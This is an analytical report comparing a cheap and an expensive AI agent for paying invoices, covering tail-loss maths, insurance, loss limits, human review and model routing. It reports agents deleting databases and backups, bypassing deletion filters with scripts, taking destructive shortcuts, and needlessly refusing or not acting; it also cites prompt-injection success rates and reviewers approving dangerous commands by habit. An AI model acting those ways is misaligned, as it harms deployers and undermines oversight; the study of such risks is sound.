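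A firm that cares only about its own survival also ignores the losses it can't pay. At an α of 1.1, the average serious error costs $110,000, but about $63,000 of that average comes from the part of each loss above $1 million. A firm with $1 million in assets would bear only about $47,000 per error on average, and its customers, suppliers and lenders would bear the rest. If it compared agents on its own losses alone, it would undervalue the safer one.

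### Insurance as an outside price

A firm that doubts its own estimates can ask an insurer for a quote on each agent. The insurer has its own money at stake and sees the losses of many deployers, so its premium is a second opinion on the loss distribution. If the policies cover the same losses, the cheap agent is worth choosing only if its premium exceeds the expensive agent's by less than $180,000 a year. An insurer using the firm's own figures, an α of 2 and a 10% charge on capital, would need about $300,000 for the cheap agent and $52,000 for the expensive one. The difference is $248,000, so the expensive agent would be the better choice.

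An insurer can often charge less than this, because it needs less capital per customer if the customers' errors are independent. The table compares 1,000 firms that all run the steady agent with 1,000 firms that all run the erratic one.

| Yearly cost per firm | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% capital charge, firm on its own | $22,000 | $497,000 |
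| 10% capital charge, 1,000 independent firms insured together | $600 | $7,500 |
| 10% capital charge, large errors hit all 1,000 firms in the same years | – | $491,000 |

Pooling removes nearly all the charge when firms' errors are independent, but almost none when the large errors share a cause. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when many agents run on one model, expected shortfall per agent has a floor, just as the variance does.

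The first row of charges also illustrates the argument in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, at the same average loss, more variable losses force an insurer to hold much more capital, which raises the customer's premium. If the tail is heavy enough, a larger pool no longer helps and cover becomes unaffordable. The argument is sound, but the tail alone needn't make cover expensive. In the example, rare $5 million errors add little to the premium if they occur independently across firms.

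The same report proposes a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

An underwriter would estimate severity from incident records and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail as badly as possible. The probability would come from ordinary test runs, and exposure would be the amount of work the agent does. The adjustments reflect the agent's design, the industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once. For the cheap agent, the expected loss is $20,000 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 tasks = $200,000, which gives a premium of about $222,000 if 10% of the premium is profit. The formula has no term for the spread of losses, so the steady agent and the erratic one would get the same premium unless the underwriter changed one of the adjustments.

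### Pricing one task at a time

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* puts the tail directly into the premium. If L is the insured loss from one task, the premium is

(1 + θ) × (average of L) + k × (average of the worst 5% of L).

The second average is the expected shortfall at the 95% level. θ is a markup on the average loss, and k is the share of the expected shortfall that the customer pays for.

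In the study's worked case, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. Almost all the risk comes from one action, which overwrites live records without a trial run. A formula based on these actions estimates a 22% chance of failure, with about $29,200 at stake. This gives an average loss of $6,453 and an expected shortfall of about $18,300. With θ at 5%, k at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, nearly twice the average loss.

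The main test used 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer, ranging from analysts who mostly looked things up, with about $2,000 of assets exposed, to finance departments with $250,000. A flat premium differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task. A premium based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions differed by $569. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while finance departments underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, this caused adverse selection, in which the low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest ones.

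Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers built the simulation. They gave each task a hidden chance of failure and generated the agent's actions from it with a little random noise, so the actions were bound to be informative about that chance. They also applied the method to 1,000 real runs of coding agents, each time leaving out one kind of customer when setting prices and then testing the prices on that kind. The pricing error fell by 69% for finance customers, from $6,080 to $1,890, and by more than 90% for the others. Here too, the researchers used their own rules to decide how much each run would have cost.

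The study also tested whether premiums would cover an insurer's claims and administration without any capital or reinsurance. Premiums from the study's own formula covered these costs in 79.8% of simulated periods with k at 1, the largest tail charge, but in only 23.8% with k at 0.3. Premiums from a rival formula, which gives a discount for collateral, covered them in 4.5%. Comparing two different formulas doesn't measure the effect of the tail charge alone. The rival's premium for the database job was about $3,700, well below the average loss, so its poor result is unsurprising.

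The higher premiums also reduced the share of simulated deployments for which cover was worthwhile, from 100% when k was 0 to 79% when k was 0.3 and 52% when k was 1. Even then, premiums fell short in one period out of five, so an insurer would still need capital.

The biggest limitation is that the loss sizes come from public cases rather than paid claims. The researchers checked their scale against 31 public events, most of which involved no agent. The losses ranged from the $812 that Air Canada owed a customer its chatbot had misinformed to a projected $2.3 billion for the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but is little evidence about whether the dollar amounts are right.

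### Who bears the loss in 2026

Without insurance, the deployer usually bears the loss. According to the same study, agent providers often disclaim consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a product's failure, such as the business a firm loses while it rebuilds a database. A deployer that assumes its provider will pay may therefore underestimate its own share of the loss.

Most existing cover for agents' errors is unplanned, which insurers call silent cover. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that don't mention AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The premium for such a policy doesn't give a firm a useful price for an agent's errors, because it stays the same when the firm switches agents. The premium may also be too low. Nearly half of the underwriters in one survey of the Lloyd's market believed that their customers managed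 AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature oversight of autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover, starting with general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property or harms someone through its advertising. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the broadest, form CG 40 47, which excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form's definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it includes both a chatbot that drafts a letter and an agent that moves money. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cites a lawyer who sees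 more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

These exclusions matter less to a firm whose agent pays invoices than to one whose agent designs machine parts, because general liability insurance would rarely cover a payment to the wrong account anyway. Cyber insurance is more relevant to that risk, as is professional liability insurance where clients suffer the loss. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that some insurers have sought approval for professional liability policies that exclude any claim resulting from AI, while leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) also found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose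 company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding coverage for it, which may be true of insurance as a whole.

Most cyber insurance policies require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do great damage with access that its owner gave it. Salangsang's example is PocketOS, a software company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. There was no intruder, and the agent used a valid access token, so the insurer might not have had to pay.

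The limit on AI claims can also be far lower than the policy's overall limit. In Salangsang's example, a firm with $5 million of cover can claim only $500,000 for a loss caused by AI. At an α of 2, that would cover the cheap agent's losses in most ordinary years, when they average $200,000. In a year with $1.2 million of losses, the firm would have to pay the remaining $700,000 itself. This cover reduces the firm's average loss much more than its need for capital, which is the opposite of what a small firm wants.

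Some insurers also exclude failures that hit many customers at once. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake. A deployer's policy may therefore exclude a shared defect in the underlying model, which could cause the deployer's worst year.

Even when a policy covers a defect, the payment depends on how the contract counts events. Suppose a faulty update causes 100 wrong payments of $20,000 each, and the firm bears the first $25,000 of every event. If the 100 payments are separate events, the insurer pays nothing. If they are one event, it pays $1,975,000, provided the policy limit is high enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that courts have often struggled with such questions. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers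 were one event or two. The paper suggests that contracts should say in advance what links related AI losses.

Dedicated insurance for agents is new. In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company planned to combine a safety standard, independent audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has since announced what it calls the first policy backed by that standard. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a standalone liability policy for smaller firms that use agents, aimed at losses that standard cyber and general liability policies don't cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

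According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the highest limits on such policies are $50 million, which is ten to a hundred times too low for the largest deployments, and the policies are expensive and often narrow. A $50 million limit would be enough for the firm in the example, even at an α of 1.1, where the cheap agent's 99.9% yearly loss is about $44 million. The firm would have trouble finding a policy that covers its own misdirected payments as well as claims from other people, and getting a quote for each agent on the same terms.

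### Harms without a price

Nagaraj and Lee doubt that a single figure can describe an agent's risk. In one session, an agent might leak customers' login details, send money to the wrong place and break a compliance rule. They argue that nobody can defend an exchange rate between such harms, and that choosing one only hides a value judgement inside a number. They propose instead setting a separate limit for each kind of harm and working out which combinations of safeguards would make an agent acceptable.

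The objection is right about some harms, but a firm that refuses to set a price still has to choose an agent. Suppose the expensive agent would prevent one leak of customer records a year and the two agents were otherwise equally risky. A firm that chose the cheap agent to save $180,000 would be valuing the prevention of that leak at less than $180,000, whether or not it wrote the figure down. Governments openly make similar judgements when they decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death on the roads. Writing the price down at least lets other people challenge it.

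That reply justifies making the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't show that the firm's price is fair to the people whose records leak, who have no say in the choice of agent. A limit on the probability of such harms is easier to defend than a price, and Abbas and colleagues use probability limits for harms that have no dollar value. Most losses from paying invoices are sums of money, so the firm can price nearly all of them.

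### Whether agents need something other than capital

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss, a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and lost money can be replaced later. A firm using agents can't make up for missing backups with spare staff time for reviewing actions, and it can't undo a leak by holding a reserve. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, when harm is irreversible, a firm can meet a strict enough limit only by preventing the action, however much it spends on detection or recovery.

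The argument combines irreversible harms that money can make good for the firm with those that it cannot, and the two call for different treatment. One of its examples is a stolen dataset, which no reserve can make private again. Another is a payment that nobody can recall, but if the money was the firm's own, a reserve of the same size replaces it completely.

A capital charge also has a narrower purpose than capital does in Nagaraj and Lee's argument. It measures how much more a risky agent costs to run, so that the firm can compare it with a safer one. It doesn't make the risky agent safe, just as a bank's capital doesn't stop its borrowers from defaulting. The objection is fair when applied to a firm that would treat the $100,000 charge as permission to give the cheap agent access to anything.

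The proof also assumes that review cannot catch an irreversible action before it happens. This holds when a monitor reads the agent's log afterwards, but not when the agent can only prepare payments and a clerk has to release them.

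## Limits, backups and human review

The firm can also keep the cheap agent and spend part of the $180,000 saving on making its serious errors rarer or less costly. Checking risky payments, or giving them to a stronger model, makes errors rarer. Narrow permissions, spending limits, working backups and a delay before changes take effect make errors less costly. Insurance does not make errors rarer or less costly. In the simulations in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a better premium formula did not change the size of the worst losses.

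Making errors rarer reduces the average yearly loss more than it reduces the loss in a very bad year, but limiting the size of each error directly removes the largest losses.

### What a loss limit does

Suppose that a limit L turns every loss above L into a loss of exactly L. A backup does roughly this, because the firm then loses the cost of restoring its data instead of the data. The average loss is the minimum loss plus the area under the exceedance curve, which now stops at L. When α is 1, that area is $10,000 × ln(L/$10,000), so the average serious error costs

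$10,000 × (1 + ln(L/$10,000)).

Without a limit the average is infinite, but even a limit of $10 million brings it down to $79,000. The two agents cost the same when the average is $20,000, which happens at a limit of $10,000 × e, or about $27,200. Below that limit the cheap agent costs less.

| Loss limit | Average serious error (α = 1) | Year with the cheap agent | Year with the expensive agent |
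|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $16,900 | $189,000 | $217,000 |
| $27,200 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| $100,000 | $33,000 | $350,000 | $233,000 |
| $1 million | $56,000 | $581,000 | $256,000 |
| $10 million | $79,000 | $811,000 | $279,000 |

The table applies the same limit to both agents. The cheap agent gains ten times as much from it because it makes ten times as many errors.

With a limit on the loss from each error, the firm needs to know much less about the tail. It can set a limit in an afternoon, while estimating α might take decades. The limit at which the two agents cost the same rises only from $27,200 to $40,000 as α rises from 1 to 1.5, and when α is 2 or more, the cheap agent costs no more than the expensive one even without a limit. If the limit is below $20,000, the cheap agent costs less whatever the distribution of losses, because no error can cost as much as the break-even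 price.

Some limits reduce losses more than the formula assumes. If the payment system holds any payment above L until a clerk releases it, a wrong payment above L costs almost nothing instead of L. At an α of 1, the average serious error is then $10,000 × ln(L/$10,000), and the agents tie when L is about $73,900. Clerks would also have to release genuine invoices above the limit, but that work would be the same with either agent.

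Limiting the loss from each error also makes very bad years much cheaper, as long as errors are independent. With a limit of $27,200 per error, the cheap agent's 99.9th-percentile yearly loss is at most $571,000, which is 21 errors at the limit. Without a limit, it is about $100 million at an α of 1.

A limit on each payment may not prevent a large loss when many errors have the same cause. A faulty update that produces 100 wrong payments of $27,200 costs $2.7 million, although no single payment breaks the rule. The firm could also cap the day's total, but the cap has to leave room for ordinary payments. If the average invoice is $2,500, the agent pays out about $1 million every working day, so a cap at that level could still let a faulty update misdirect up to $1 million. A much lower cap on payments to accounts the firm has never paid before would interfere less with routine invoices.

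### Limits that fail

A limit protects the firm only if the agent's error doesn't remove it too. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the database and its backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Even occasional failures of the limit matter. Suppose that α is 1, the limit is $20,000, and an error that gets past it can cost up to $10 million. The average error costs $16,900 when the limit holds and $79,000 when it fails. If the limit fails in about 5% of serious errors, the overall average reaches $20,000 and the cheap agent's advantage disappears.

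Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. In the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of the harm was permanent. Reporting bias probably inflates that share, but the reports show clearly how limits fail:

- Filters that block the usual deletion command don't stop an agent from deleting files with a short Python script.
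- Sandboxes restrict which files an agent can reach, but leave those files unprotected. They also block legitimate work, so users turn them off.
- Git, the tool programmers use to keep old versions of their code, stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that avoids these weaknesses by holding back every change an agent makes until the user accepts it. The agent cannot accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it.

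For invoices, the agent can prepare payments during the day and release them together in the evening, after a check of the whole batch. A hundred payments to new accounts would stand out in a batch, though each might look normal alone. Delay doesn't help with leaks, because a leaked password can't be made secret again, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

Testing a limit takes far fewer trials than testing an agent, which can take 300,000 clean runs. The firm can show with 95% confidence that a backup fails less than 5% of the time by restoring it successfully 59 times in a row. The tests should include attempts to delete the backup with the agent's own password, since a test that only restores data would have missed the weakness at PocketOS.

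### Checking a small share of the tasks

Suppose the firm has clerks check 5% of the cheap agent's tasks before any money is sent, at $10 per check, or $50,000 a year. If the checks stop 90% of serious errors, one error a year remains, the same as with the expensive agent. The cheap agent then costs $70,000 a year including the checks, compared with $200,000 for the expensive agent.

The saving shrinks quickly as the firm checks more tasks. At $10 a check, checking 18.8% of tasks costs $188,000 and brings the total to $208,000, more than the expensive agent costs. The firm can afford to check at most 18% of tasks at that price, 9% at $20 a check, and 0.8% at $220.

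The calculation also holds only if the checked 5% contains nearly all the serious errors. A random 5% would contain, on average, one such error every two years. The firm therefore needs a way to pick out risky tasks, such as payments to a new account, changes to a supplier's bank details, or amounts far above the supplier's usual invoice.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tested this kind of selection on the same 1,000 real coding runs it used for pricing. Its rule calls for a review when the expected loss prevented exceeds the cost of the review, which the researchers set at $20 to $220 depending on the customer. The rule can be applied during a run, before an irreversible step. In the database repair described earlier, it would call for a review at the step that overwrites live records.

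| Control | Share of runs reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Review every run that uses a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The selective rule cut the worst losses by 72%. The AI panel cut them by the same amount but used almost three times as many reviews. As in the pricing test, only the agents' actions were real. The researchers also assumed the cost of a review and the share of the loss it would prevent. The same rules both estimated the losses and chose the runs to review, which favours the selective method.

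In a separate test in the study, covering 5,000 coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the 5% of runs with the highest scores would include only about one in eight of the failures, while the firm's plan needs at least nine in ten. Failing a coding task is not the same as causing a large loss, and a changed bank account is probably a much clearer warning than that score. Still, the firm should check how many past errors its warning signs would have caught before it counts on saving $130,000.

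Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in *READY or Not*, a 2026 test of business agents, two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target. On the firm's 100,000 tasks, at $10 a check, that difference would cost $96,000 a year. A deployer that plans to review an agent's work should therefore compare how easy each agent's failures are to spot, as well as how many there are.

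### Sending risky steps to a stronger model

The firm could instead send the riskiest 5% of invoices to the expensive agent. Those 5,000 tasks would cost $10,000 and the remaining 95,000 would cost $19,000, for a total of $29,000. If the riskiest 5% would produce nine of the cheap agent's ten errors, and the expensive agent errs a tenth as often on them, the firm would have 1.9 serious errors a year. Compared with using the expensive agent for everything, it would save $171,000 and have 0.9 more errors, so the plan pays off unless the average error costs more than $190,000.

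Routing also costs $41,000 a year less than the clerks, who cost $70,000 and leave one error a year. The clerks stop 0.9 more errors a year than routing, so they are worth the extra money only if an average error costs more than about $46,000. The weak point is the assumption that the expensive agent keeps its tenfold advantage on the hardest invoices, because routing gains nothing if a confusing letter misleads both agents.

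*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model for each step instead of for the whole task, because a task that starts out easy can become risky halfway through. A small model does the work, and a program estimates at each step how likely the small model is to fail the task. If the risk is high, a large model takes over that step.

| Test | Small model alone | With routing | Steps sent to the large model | Large model alone |
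|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% | 98.7% |
| Technical work on a command line | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% | 98.1% |

Routing worked best in the text game, where it nearly matched the large model with fewer than half the steps. On the command line, it trailed the large model by almost five points. Hemadri and colleagues also trained the router to avoid its worst outcomes under simulated disruptions, such as tools that stop responding. A stricter version of this requirement raised the success rate from 97.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the share of steps sent to the large model from 27% to 57%. These rates count failed tasks, most of which would be ordinary for a deployer, so they don't show whether routing would prevent the rare expensive failures.

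In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) study which cases to switch to an alternative if the firm wants to change its existing practice as little as possible. They prove that the best rule switches only the cases where the alternative most reduces the chance of a loss above a chosen size. Their method sets the cutoff from past cases with known outcomes and, for caution, counts one more large loss than it finds. To keep large losses below one in 100,000 tasks, the firm would need at least 99,999 past cases, none of which would have led to a large loss under the new rule. With fewer cases, the method sends every task to the alternative.

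Small risks can also add up within one task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each task a single risk budget for all its steps. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, gives each a risk score and averages the scores with the most weight on the worst. If the average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step, returns to the previous state and tries something else, up to three times in one setting, before stopping the task.

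Pan and colleagues tested the system mainly against attackers. When attackers hid instructions in material that GPT-5.2 read, the system cut their success rate from 63% to 42%, with no loss of performance on ordinary work. Without the extra weight on the worst outcomes, attackers succeeded 69% of the time, so the plain average offered no protection in this test. A 42% success rate is still far too high for an agent that can send money. The budget is in points that fixed rules and a language model assign, so it doesn't limit the firm's loss in dollars.

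### Reviewers who approve by habit

Human review only works if reviewers notice errors, and they may not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

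An automated check rejected 89% of the same commands. It missed only six of the 143 dangerous commands that people caught, so adding the human reviewers would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells the agent and published the study to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automated check. The testers were working on an artificial project, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, but a clerk who has approved hundreds of correct invoices is in a similar position. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

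Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each programmer's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

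Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than growing, justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. However, better code would also attract fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Without a count of the bugs that got through, the data can't show whether the approvals were careless or deserved.

The information reviewers see also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke the user's instructions because of something the agent had done earlier, such as copying private data into a file it now wanted to send. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the request, 32.5% when they saw a full log of the agent's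 actions, and 24.2% when they saw a summary of what the request would lead to. The difference between the log and the summary is small enough to be chance.

The table applies these results to the firm, assuming that the 5% of tasks it checks contain all ten serious errors.

| Share of errors that reviewers stop | Serious errors left each year | Cost of review per error stopped | Average loss above which the expensive agent is cheaper |
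|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the firm's plan) | 1.0 | $5,600 | none |
| 75.8% (summary of consequences) | 2.4 | $6,600 | $92,000 |
| 45% (short description) | 5.5 | $11,100 | $29,000 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 8.6 | $36,800 | $17,000 |

In the last row, review makes the cheap agent a worse choice. The break-even price was $20,000 without review, but with review the firm would pay $36,800 to prevent each error.

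The rates from Hossain and colleagues are probably too optimistic for the firm. Half of the requests in their study were unsafe, while only one in 500 of the clerks' checks would involve a serious error, so the clerks would have less reason to keep looking.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor sign of whether they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. They were about equally confident on every task, although their ability to spot defects varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected results but never made the one check that would have exposed the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a clearer display of an agent's work. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it didn't make them more accurate.

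The firm can estimate the share of errors its clerks catch by planting fake ones. Adding 100 fake wrong payments to the year's 5,000 checks would cost about $1,000 and give an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points. Seeing errors more often might also keep the clerks more alert.

An automated check could come first, but the 89% in Anthropic's test may not carry over to invoices. A dangerous command often looks dangerous, whereas a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment, so the reviewer has to compare it with something outside the agent's work. At the rate Erol and colleagues used for a customer-service worker, $10 pays for about half an hour, enough time for a clerk to phone the supplier on a known number and confirm the account. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically spent 16 to 39 seconds on a decision.

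## When the cheaper agent is a false economy

A cheaper agent is a false economy if its errors cost the deployer more than its lower price saves. For the firm's cheap agent, that conclusion needs four premises:

- The cheap agent makes more serious errors than the expensive one in this deployment.
- The extra losses, priced at the firm's tolerance for risk, exceed the $180,000 saving.
- The firm itself bears those losses.
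- The firm cannot limit the losses more cheaply than by buying the expensive agent.

If any one of them is false, the firm has no reason, on this argument, to pay for the expensive agent.

### Whether the cheap agent makes more serious errors

In the example, the cheap agent makes ten serious errors a year and the expensive one makes one. Tests of real models have found both wider and much narrower gaps. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks inside copies of software projects and recorded what each model did to the files and data. In 186 tasks, the request was reasonable and nobody was attacking the model, but it could take a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database instead of changing one part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm in 60.2% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in 60.6%. Among open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B did harm in 64.0% and the far smaller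 Qwen3.5-9B in 75.0%. These rates leave out runs in which the model failed or refused without good reason.

The worst of these four did harm about 1.25 times as often as the best. If the firm's agents differed by that factor and the expensive one still made one serious error a year, the cheap one would make one extra error every four years. The break-even price of an error would then rise from $20,000 to about $730,000. But Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard, so their ratio may not hold for ordinary invoices.

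A more capable model can also do more harm because it gets more done. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or needlessly refused 13.8% of the 716 tasks, about half as many as the older DeepSeek-V3 (26.1%). But it did harm in about 69% of all its runs, compared with about 54% for the older model.

Other models do less harm partly because they do less work. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks where they must piece the danger together from what they see. Proprietary models took the harmful action far less often than the others, but three of the five did so partly by not acting. Those three finished 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, while the open-weight and flagship models finished 91.8% to 99.6%. An expensive agent like these three would make few serious errors but fail often, and the failures would show up in the firm's cost per success.

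Buying a more capable model from the same developer does not guarantee safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, compared models within each of six organisations. The correlation between capability and safety was positive in some organisations, negative in others, and near zero on average.

Cheaper models did better in the test closest to the firm's own work. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a system of agents that resolves errors in supplier invoices for a company that processes over $75 billion of invoices a year. On 44 test invoices, the premium setup resolved 91% without human help, a budget setup resolved 95%, and a mid-priced setup resolved 100%. Every failure occurred in spotting duplicate invoices, where the most capable model hedged on borderline cases.

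Teo admits that the sample is small, and a gap of four invoices could easily be due to chance. The test also measures ordinary failures. Sending an invoice to a clerk costs a few dollars, but paying the same invoice twice could be a serious error. An agent that made no serious errors on 44 invoices could still make one in every 15 tasks, at the 95% confidence limit.

The firm therefore has to count errors on its own invoices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues more generally that nobody can price an agent's risk from the model's name alone, because the same model causes different losses for different customers, tasks and assets.

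### Whether the extra losses exceed the saving

If the tenfold gap in errors is real, the choice depends on the tail exponent α, which determines the average cost of a serious error. Each total in the table is the yearly running cost plus the average yearly loss.

| Tail exponent α | Year with the cheap agent | Year with the expensive agent | Better choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $170,000 | $215,000 | Cheap, by $45,000 |
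| 2 | $220,000 | $220,000 | Tie |
| 1.5 | $320,000 | $230,000 | Expensive, by $90,000 |
| 1.1 | $1.12 million | $310,000 | Expensive, by $810,000 |

These totals include no charge for risk. With a 10% yearly charge on the capital needed for bad years, the two deployments tie at an α of about 2.4 instead of 2.

Wrongly choosing the cheap agent can cost the firm far more than wrongly choosing the expensive one. Even if every serious error cost the minimum of $10,000, the cheap agent would save the firm only $90,000 a year, while its potential losses have no limit unless the firm sets one. If the firm believes that α is either 3 or 1.5, the cheap agent is the better bet only when the firm is more than two-thirds sure that α is 3. If the alternative to 3 is 1.1, the firm has to be about 95% sure.

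The firm will need a long time to become that sure from experience, because the two cases differ mainly in how often errors cost more than $100,000. The cheap agent would have a 99% chance of going a year without such an error if α were 3 and a 73% chance if α were 1.5, so a year without one is weak evidence that the tail is light.

The firm can ask which values of α would change its choice and whether those values are plausible. If all its evidence puts α between 2.5 and 4, it doesn't need a more precise estimate, because the cheap agent wins throughout that range. Estimates from other fields are less helpful. The rough figure of 1.3 for large US banks points to the expensive agent, while those for blockchain lending point to either agent, depending on whether the largest loss is included.

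Choosing the wrong agent also costs little on average when α is close to the value at which the two agents cost the same. The cheap agent costs $22,500 a year more than the expensive one if α is 1.8, and $30,000 less if α is 2.5. A firm that has narrowed α to that range should not spend $100,000 to narrow it further.

### An average that improves while the worst case gets worse

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay a Cambridge student entered for a risk-management prize, reports that when an organisation adopts AI without controls, average errors fall by 38% while losses in the worst quarters rise by 56%. These figures seem to support the case against judging AI by averages.

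Both figures come from a simulation of 200 imaginary employees, which Hatmi calls a stress test and not a forecast. Conditions are normal in 92% of the simulated quarters, but in the other 8% the AI becomes less reliable and an outside shock hits the organisation at the same time. Hatmi based the 8% on how often large IT projects fail catastrophically, and assumed that the two events coincide. The worst-quarter figure is the loss that only one quarter in 100 exceeds, which falls among the crisis quarters. The 56% therefore depends heavily on Hatmi's assumptions about crises.

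The mechanism is that employees who defer to the same AI make the same mistakes. If N decisions each have an error rate p, and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Suppose AI cuts the error rate on 200 decisions from 8% to 5% but raises the correlation between errors from zero to 0.1. The average number of errors falls from 16 to 10, but the standard deviation rises from 3.8 to 14.1, so the worst outcomes can be worse even though the average is better.

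The essay is little help in choosing which agent to buy, because it compares AI with no AI. Employees might defer even more readily to the expensive agent. Hatmi's remedies don't involve a stronger model. In the simulation, spreading work across several AI providers cut the extra tail risk by about 15%, and requiring employees to form their own judgement before consulting the AI cut it by 36%.

### Who bears the losses

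If an agent pays the firm's own money into the wrong account, the firm loses whatever it cannot recover. If the agent harms customers or suppliers, others may bear some of the loss. Hatmi assumes that a corporation absorbs all of its worst losses, a mid-sized firm about 60%, and an AI start-up about 10%, because a start-up that fails leaves its clients and investors with the rest. The table applies these shares to the firm's two offers.

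| Share of each loss that the deployer bears | Average loss at which the agents cost it the same | Tail exponent α with this average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | 2 |
| 60% | $33,000 | 1.43 |
| 10% | $200,000 | 1.05 |

At an α of 1.5, the cheap agent causes $270,000 a year more in losses than the expensive one. A start-up that bore a tenth of those extra losses would pay $27,000 and save $180,000, so the cheap agent would be a good buy for the start-up. Other people would bear the remaining $243,000.

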